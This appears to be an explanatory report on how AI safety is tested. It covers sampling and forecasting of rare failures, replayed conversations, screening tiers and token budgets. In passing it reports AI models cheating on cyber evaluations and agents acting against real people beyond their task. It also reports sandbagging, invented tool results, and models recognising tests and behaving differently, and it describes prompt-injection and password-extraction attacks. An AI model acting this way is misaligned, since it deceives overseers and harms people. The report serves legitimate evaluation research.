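| Class | Share of users | Expected rate of serious errors | Sample in proportion to size | Sample by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants asking in fluent English | 85% | 0.1% | 8,500 | 6,247 |
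| Applicants with limited English | 12% | 1% | 1,200 | 2,776 |
| People asking on behalf of a disabled relative | 3% | 2% | 300 | 977 |

A simple random sample would need about 14,300 conversations to estimate the overall error rate as precisely.

The formula treats every error as equally bad. A tester who wants to estimate total harm can multiply each group's WS by the severity of an error for that group. If a mistake harmed the disabled relatives five times as much as other applicants, their sample would grow from 977 to about 3,500.

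The city has to guess the error rates before it has measured them, perhaps from a small pilot. If a group has no failures in the pilot, S is zero and the formula gives that group no further tests. It is safer to use the upper limit from the rule of three instead of zero. The tester also has to know that a group exists and recognise its conversations, which depends on the estimates of who the users are.

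### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Even a well-divided sample will miss failures that happen once in several million conversations. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that so many people use these models that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

One option is to get more information from each test. A model's responses to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try might get a harmful one on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries can both pass an ordinary test even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a billion and one in a hundred.

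Their method starts with a test set of perhaps 1,000 queries and measures the elicitation probability p of each. The tester can do this by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, it is much cheaper to read off the probability that the model assigns to that text. The next step turns each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them, relating each score to the share of queries that score at least as high:

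ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The worst of n queries should be about as bad as the worst 1/n of all queries. Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(ln n + b)/a, which the tester converts back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, from a few decades of records, how high a river might rise in a century. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

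Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6 and the worst has one of 1 in 10^4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the worst hundredth of queries and the worst thousandth. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. An exponent of 1.8 is a probability of about 1 in 60, so a tester who had never seen a failure would still have reason to expect one as the number of queries grows.

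Queries that each carry little risk can together make a harmful response likely. If 100,000 queries each had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. They also forecast the share of queries whose chance of producing a harmful response exceeds a chosen threshold.

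Most of their tests used Claude models from 2024 and queries that another model had written to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the errors could be very large, and averaged 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

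Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which isn't quite what a safety team wants to know. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

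Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such forecasts that lets a tester penalise underestimates more heavily.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to use its computing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could have a cheap model write many attacks or a better model write fewer, at 10 to 100 times the price per attack. The team tried 100 to 1,000 attacks from each and forecast which model's full batch would contain the most effective one. It chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two batches differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The gain was modest, but many of the mistakes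 were between batches that were almost equally good, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

The straight line works only if the worst queries in the test resemble the worst ones after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

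A simple game illustrates how this can happen. A model has to keep a password secret, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. Most of the prompts are moderately difficult tricks, but 0.32% end in text that a search program has optimised to defeat the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. The line fitted to the test therefore describes the ordinary tricks quite well but badly underestimates the worst prompt in the deployment.

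A better formula can't fix this if the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make its worst scores easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large pretend deployment, used the test set to forecast the worst scores in the pretend deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. The most successful prompts also became much less likely to get the password.

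A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. In one run without the usual protection, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore applies only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk. Another version, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

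It is too early to rely on this for a large commercial model. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, most of the tasks were artificial, and the training needs scores for large sets of prompts. The training also makes the test less useful as an independent check, because a model may learn to score well without becoming safer. In the password game, a model could have learned to give away the password later in its reply, in a part the score didn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked over 8,000 longer replies from each of the trained models they audited and found no leaks.

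Another approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) by altering a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, sampling from that version, and giving each response a weight:

weight = probability of the response from the original model / probability from the unsafe version

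If a harmful response has a one-in-a-million chance in the original model and a one-in-ten chance in the unsafe version, each occurrence in the unsafe version counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 occurrences, which gives the correct failure rate for the original, one in a million. Sampling the original directly would take millions of responses to find a few. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second version. It stops the original model partway through its responses and spends more of the sampling budget on continuing those that look most likely to end in a failure.

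These methods need far fewer samples once the tester has the right queries, but they don't show what people will ask. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This hardly matters when the failure is an offensive word, but it would matter when testing an agent with access to real computers.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with a popular product already has a large collection of realistic queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes how to use them to forecast a new model's behaviour. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the user, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. Software searches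 these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After the release, the researchers repeat the measurements on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its 20 categories of misbehaviour included forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. Another AI model did the grading.

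One aim of the simulation was to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). With so few comparisons, these percentages are imprecise. Three of the existing test's six misses were about extremist content, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

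The simulation also estimates how often a behavior occurs, which a collection of difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, with most forecasts within 2 to 5 times the real rate. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the best and worst, as occurrences per 100,000 responses.

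| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

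The last row contains the largest error, a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of it to differences between the simulation and the real environment. The large errors remained even when they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, which removes any change in what users ask. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated responses and the software ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a copy of the environment more easily than they can predict users.

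A tester could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the study's main measure (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. A safety team most wants to know about these categories, but it doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

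Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. These weren't significantly better than either the old rates or the difficult prompts. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the results. The new forecasts beat the difficult prompts, though by less once an error was corrected. They don't count the corrected result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

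OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the method for a release in July. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Good evidence shows that replaying conversations is informative, but so far little of it comes from forecasts that OpenAI recorded before a launch and checked afterwards.

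### What the replay can't see

The simulation represents only the conversations OpenAI used. Williams and colleagues left out programmers' use of the API, business accounts, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Like the usage studies, the simulation therefore misses people who reach the model through another company's app and many privacy-conscious users.

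The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but behaviour at that rate would still occur 500 times in 100 million messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations in future and correcting for it, as in stratified sampling.

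Replay has an advantage over artificial tests, which models often recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conversations from conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, any extrapolation from that test will be too optimistic.

This advantage may be shrinking for agents, whose work depends on files, websites and other programs that a simulation has to imitate. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had another model simulate the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the previous model. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although the figures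 aren't directly comparable because several models produced that traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had shown suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. Astra might still have suspected a test without writing it down. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

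Outside testers rarely have a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public conversations correctly identified 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside tester could use them for a rough comparison of companies' chatbots, though nobody has shown that they work as well for models from other developers. Testers are unlikely to learn much about agents from them.

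### When future users differ from past ones

All these methods assume that future users will resemble the ones in the test. The rule of three requires a random sample of future conversations. The forecasts from the ten highest scores require a test set that includes the rare kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Replay works only if people use the new model much as they used the old one.

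Stratified sampling lets the tester recalculate the total without running another test if the mix of groups shifts but each group's error rate stays the same. In the housing example, if applicants with limited English made up 24% of users instead of 12%, and fluent speakers made up 73%, the expected number of people harmed would rise from 530 to 746.

Ordinary changes in what people asked had little effect on the method's results in the GPT-5 series. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. Using the most recent conversations might help. They warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large jump in what a model can do.

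New features are harder because nobody has used them yet. OpenAI's dots can act without being prompted, and a simulation that starts from a user's message has no such message to replay. We can put a number on the problem. If a share s of future conversations is of a new kind that the test doesn't contain, the most a clean test can promise about the overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

The second term assumes the worst, that every new conversation fails. With a million clean conversations and s at 1%, the first term is 0.0003% and the second is 1%. Replaying more old conversations would shrink only the first term. A tester would learn more from a few hundred people trying the new feature, even though 300 clean trials would only show that its failure rate is probably below 1%.

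The new kind of conversation can matter even if it is very rare. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of queries can differ by any amount in their worst cases even when they are almost identical by standard statistical measures. A trial with early users might therefore closely match later traffic in topics, languages and conversation length but miss the worst failures.

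Deliberate attackers break the assumption in a different way, because they choose their queries according to what works. A random sample shows how often people find a weakness by accident, but an attacker who finds one can reuse and share it, so a query that was one in ten million may become common within days. Attackers can also succeed through repetition alone. If a query works once in 60 tries on average, an attacker who sends it 180 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

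Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't adapt to the model's answers, and they say real attackers may. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled when the test prompts came from the mildest family of tricks and the deployment prompts came from the others. Training the model on the same mismatch restored the improvement, but only because they had examples of the harsher prompts, and a developer doesn't have examples of attacks that nobody has invented.

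Red-teaming tests a model by attacking it, and OpenAI says its simulations don't replace this. Red-teaming usually measures the chance that an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27% for the previous model. These figures measure how well the models resist known attacks, but a developer can't use them to estimate the number of victims without also knowing how many people will attack and how often.

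## Can cheap tests decide where the expensive tests go?

A tester who can't examine every deployment in depth can give each one a screening test, a cheap first test whose result determines whether the deployment gets a more expensive one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was trying a version of this in 2024, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing.

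| Tier | Work | Time | When AISI uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting | First, to look for possible problems |
| Standard | Staff adapt tests to the model, devise new attacks and read individual results, with some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks | Light tests suggest that the model is more capable than earlier ones in a worrying area |
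| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people do a dangerous task | Several weeks | The model's abilities have jumped, or standard tests give worrying results |

AISI called the tiers a work in progress. It didn't know how well results in one tier predict results in the next, or where light tests would miss a dangerous ability.

The trigger for standard tests compares a model with the best earlier models. But AISI was mostly choosing models likely to match or beat those, so many could trigger the standard tests. The tiers may therefore be more useful for deciding which risks to examine in a model than which models to examine. Running all three tiers in sequence would also take about a month or more, much longer than testers usually get.

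AISI has continued to use methods from all three tiers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists methods ranging from automatically graded questions to expert red-teaming and studies of human users. AISI doesn't apply every method to every kind of risk. This selective use is consistent with saving the expensive methods for worrying cases, but it doesn't show that AISI uses results from the cheap tests to choose where to run the expensive ones.

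Some expert work is quick. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes how AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Two problems have since made the tiers harder to run. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so staff can't trust an automated score without checking it. In August it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the work could resume, with live monitoring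 and tighter limits on internet access. During such a pause, a screen can flag a model for a test that nobody can run.

### What a screen saves

Suppose 100 deployments are waiting and 5 of them are dangerous, but nobody knows which. A full test takes 4 weeks and always identifies a dangerous deployment, so testing everything would take 400 weeks. A screen takes 0.2 weeks (one working day). It catches 80% of the dangerous deployments and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

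screening: 100 × 0.2 = 20 weeks

deployments flagged: (5 × 0.8) + (95 × 0.1) = 13.5

full tests: 13.5 × 4 = 54 weeks

total: 20 + 54 = 74 weeks

The team saves 326 weeks and misses one dangerous deployment on average. About 70% of the deployments it tests in full are safe, compared with 95% without the screen. If the team had only 74 weeks and chose deployments for full tests at random, it would test 18 or 19 and find about 0.9 dangerous ones, compared with 4 with the screen.

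The saving depends heavily on how many safe deployments the screen flags. If it flagged 60% of them, the total would rise to 264 weeks, which could easily happen with a trigger that nearly every new model sets off.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

An average of one miss means a 67% chance of missing at least one of the five dangerous deployments. That may be acceptable if the danger is a fault that the developer can fix after a few complaints, but not if the deployment could help someone start an epidemic.

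Testing the 86.5 deployments that passed the screen would take the team another 346 weeks and find one more dangerous deployment on average. The staff would cost about $2.3 million, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical hire in the US government. Many harms far smaller than a catastrophe would be worth that much to prevent. The main reason to screen is therefore that there are too few testers, and much less that missing a dangerous deployment is tolerable.

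If the team can't get more testers, dropping the screen would make a catastrophe more likely, because the team would find fewer of the dangerous deployments. Instead, it could lower the bar for a full test, so that the screen catches, say, 98% of the dangerous deployments but wrongly flags 40% of the safe ones. It could run a second, different screen with the same accuracy on every deployment that passes the first. Or it could fully test the ten deployments that could do the most damage, without screening them first.

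| Plan | Weeks | Dangerous deployments missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Test everything in full | 400 | 0 |
| One screen | 74 | 1 |
| One screen with a lower bar | 192 | 0.1 |
| Two different screens | 129 | 0.2 |
| Full tests for the ten with the worst potential harm, one screen for the rest | 107 | 0.9 |

The last plan still misses almost as many dangerous deployments, assuming they are equally common in both groups, but none of the misses is among the ten that could do the most damage. Skipping the screen for those ten also follows from value of information, because a screening result is worth nothing if the team would do the full test anyway.

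The figure for two screens depends on their mistakes being independent. If the second screen misses the same deployment that the first missed, the team spends about 51 extra weeks and finds nothing. Two sets of automated questions with the same short time limit could well fail this way.

It is also hard to measure how often a screen misses dangerous deployments. If there are five, the screen needs a 99.8% chance of catching each one to keep the chance of missing any at 1%. By the rule of three, a tester could show this with 95% confidence only if the screen caught every one of about 1,500 systems known to be dangerous. Showing that it catches at least 80% would take 14 such systems, again with no misses. Nobody has 1,500 known dangerous AI systems to test a screen on, so trust in a screen for catastrophes has to come mainly from understanding how it works.

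### How much testing is proportionate?

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) is about how much testing a regulator can fairly demand. EU law already requires the regulator's measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and the paper applies those three conditions to AI tests.

A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, relevant to that risk and scientifically rigorous. It should also be sensitive enough to detect a change in ability, which rules out a test that every model passes.

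A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes staff time, computing, and intrusion, such as demanding access to sensitive parts of the model. A test is balanced if its burden isn't out of proportion to what it reveals. Whether a test is balanced depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the tester is in that assessment, and how large the company is.

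For example, suppose two tests are equally informative, but one takes two weeks and the other five. The five-week test is unnecessary. A third test that takes ten weeks and is slightly more informative may be necessary, since no quicker test provides as much information, but still be unbalanced for a model that looks harmless.

The paper graphs this as burden against information. Each testing method has a curve, because a tester can run the same method with more tasks or better tools. The outer edge of all the curves is the Pareto frontier, where a tester can't get more information without more burden. Necessity rules out every test that isn't on the frontier, and balancing means choosing a point along it.

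The paper's case study is about an attacker who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three ways to test for this:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. It is cheap and simple to set up.
- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and has a wider range of tasks, so it can show more precisely where a model fails. Staff have to set up several computer systems to run it.
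- CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, which makes its results more reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive.

A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to the other tests only if there are signs of higher risk. HonestCyberEval suits this role because it is easier than a real attack. A model that can't exploit a flaw when given the code probably can't find and exploit one unaided. The test will raise false alarms, since a model that succeeds may still be harmless in practice, but false alarms are better than misses when a miss could be catastrophic.

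A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. It might have failed because the developer's filters blocked the request, it ran out of compute, or it did badly on purpose. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

The three conditions are a sensible checklist, but they aren't yet enough for a regulator to choose a test. Mougan and colleagues don't quantify how burdensome or informative the three tests are, and they accept that the final choice is partly a value judgement. Considering company size is also a problem for the people the test protects, since a small company's model could hurt them just as badly as a large company's.

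*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would first get cheap tests of its general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated chats. A model that scored below a set threshold and showed no warning signs would usually need no further safety benchmarks. The others would get targeted tests for dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Models meant for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would get the targeted tests regardless of their scores, much like the ten deployments that skip the screen in the example.

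This exception matters because general ability is a doubtful guide to danger. Vanschoren warns that a model well behind the leaders can still have dangerous tendencies that general tests often don't measure. A mediocre model with unusually good knowledge of biology could therefore pass the first tier. So could a weak companion chatbot with 50 million users, although another study in the same series covers reach. Vanschoren would leave the threshold to a group of experts from several fields, so the number of models the first tier would clear is unknown.

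### Stopping a test early

Testers can also save effort within a single test. A typical test might ask a model 200 questions ten times each, or 2,000 runs, even if the score is clear after 500. AISI's free optstop software monitors the results and ends the test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the software's two stopping rules.

After each batch of runs, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score. The first rule stops the test when this interval is narrow enough. Pilditch used 97% intervals and a target width of 5 percentage points, so a test might stop when the score is probably between 81% and 86%. The second rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, since more runs would add little. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

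optstop applies the rules to single questions and to whole groups of questions, so it can stop repeating an easy question while it continues with a difficult one. The questions need to be in random order. Otherwise an early stop might measure only the easy ones.

Early stopping is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success at a dangerous task may be what the tester is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to shrink to 1 point instead of 5.

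Pilditch ran nine tests to the end, each with about 2,000 runs, and recorded where optstop would have stopped them. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average, and by 2.2 at most. Three tests had pass/fail scores. One gave GPT-3.5 Turbo difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, and the other two gave GPT-4o the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. The other six tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

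The savings were larger for tests with continuous scores (93–97% of runs) than for pass/fail tests (59–84%), because a pass or fail gives less information than a mark out of 100. A test with fewer questions or repeats would have fewer runs to save.

These results provide little evidence about rare dangerous abilities. The lowest success rate in the nine tests was about 5%, so optstop's extra caution below 1% never came into effect. Pilditch tested that caution separately on simulated data in which the model succeeded 0.65% of the time. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, while with it, optstop continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8%.

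That check applied the extra caution to any estimate below 10%, a more generous setting than the standard 1%. At 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it. The error was on the safe side because it made the model look more capable, but a tester looking for rare abilities should probably raise the setting.

What a test counts as success also matters, because optstop's extra caution applies only to low scores. Suppose a model refuses 199 of every 200 dangerous requests. If refusals count as successes, the score is 99.5% and optstop will stop early. Counting harmful answers instead gives a score of 0.5%, so optstop will require more runs.

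### How small budgets hide ability

A cheap test of an AI agent usually limits how long the agent can work. Testers set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to finishing.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with much higher token limits than usual. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a safety threshold.

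The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Every model would therefore fail a screen capped at 2.5 million tokens, including those that could carry out the whole attack with a higher limit.

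AISI also estimated how long a cyber task can take a human before the leading models' success rate falls below 80%. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported in May that the longest task in AISI's tests was 12 hours. AISI had kept the 2.5 million limit to compare new results with old ones.

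Larger budgets help more in some areas than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the models' average gain from the usual budget to the larger one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
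|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already use large token budgets, so their small gains don't show that a small budget would be enough. AISI found that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance had levelled off within the test's usual budget, which is small. Screening with a small budget therefore looks much safer for medical questions than for hacking. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own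 work, for example by running a program to see if it works.

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when told whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 without that feedback. An attacker can often get similar feedback by seeing whether a break-in works, but someone following instructions for a weapon may not learn whether they were right until much later.

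McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally did better at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small-budget screen would therefore tend to underestimate the newest models most, but it may still rank models correctly. In AISI's cyber tests, one recent model's task length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget, while the leading models' rose from 2 hours to 14. The leaders' task length was about three times as long as the other model's at the small budget and three and a half times as long at the large one. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different calculations. It suggests that a trigger based on beating earlier models may work better at a small budget than a fixed threshold does, although neither works when every model scores zero.

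More computing helps only up to a point. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance levelled off as attempts got longer. Making more attempts helped less than it might have because the models were poor at recognising which of their answers was right. The paper didn't test methods that shorten an agent's record of what it has done so far. AISI used such a method to keep its agents going, which may explain part of the difference in results.

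### Do the two results conflict?

AISI found that testers can skip most of their runs and also that their tests are too small. These findings are compatible because optstop reduces the number of attempts, while the budget limits the length of each one. AISI's *Optimal stopping* refers to the finding about small budgets and presents optstop as a way to cope with the cost of larger ones.

Pilditch's own tests show why a precise score isn't enough. To get low, middling and high scores from the same model, he limited Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. With continuous scores, the model scored about 61 points out of 100 higher at 5,000 tokens than at 50, and the gap was about 60 on the shortened tests. At 50 tokens, optstop accurately measured how well the model writes in only a few sentences, but that score is of little use to anyone who wants to know how well it can write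 with more room.

The extra caution for rare successes protects only against bad luck, such as when a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts fails the first 100. It doesn't help when the token limit is too low, because an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens will fail a task that needs 30 million, however many times it tries.

The two methods compete for the same computing, and early stopping probably can't save enough to cover all of the increase. If a pass/fail test saves between 59% and 84% of its runs, the tester can use about 2.4 to 6 times as many tokens for each remaining run, but going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes 20 times as many. Larger budgets can also reduce the savings by raising scores from near zero toward the middle, where they take more runs to measure. Measuring a 30% success rate takes about 4.4 times as many independent runs as measuring a 5% rate with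 the same precision. All of the savings figures come from tests with short answers, so the savings may be smaller for agents.

A well-funded tester can still afford these sums. AISI paid about $10 per run on average at the 50-million-token limit. At that price, ten attempts at each of the 71 short cyber challenges in its current set would cost about $7,100, roughly the weekly cost of the technical hire in IFP's estimate. A screen can therefore take little staff time and still give the agent plenty of tokens, as long as the developer's access limits allow it. A tester with little money could look for the budget at which the total cost per success is lowest, as Irregular suggests, though a well-funded attacker might spend more.

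A tester who can't give every deployment a large token budget can test each one at a few small budgets and see whether the score is still rising. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In its example, the rate rose from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. A model that scores close to zero at 1 million tokens and 5% at 2 million should therefore get a longer test, even if 5% is below the threshold for concern.

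This won't work for a task that no model can finish on a small budget, because the score stays at zero instead of rising. AISI is developing ways to predict large-budget results from small-budget runs and to find the smallest budget that is still informative. For now, it tests at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

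## How do developers decide what to test, and when?

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most serious risks from their most advanced models. In its framework, a company lists the risks it watches for, the threshold of ability at which each becomes dangerous, and the releases that staff must check against those thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July 2026.

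OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI ability that enables it. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

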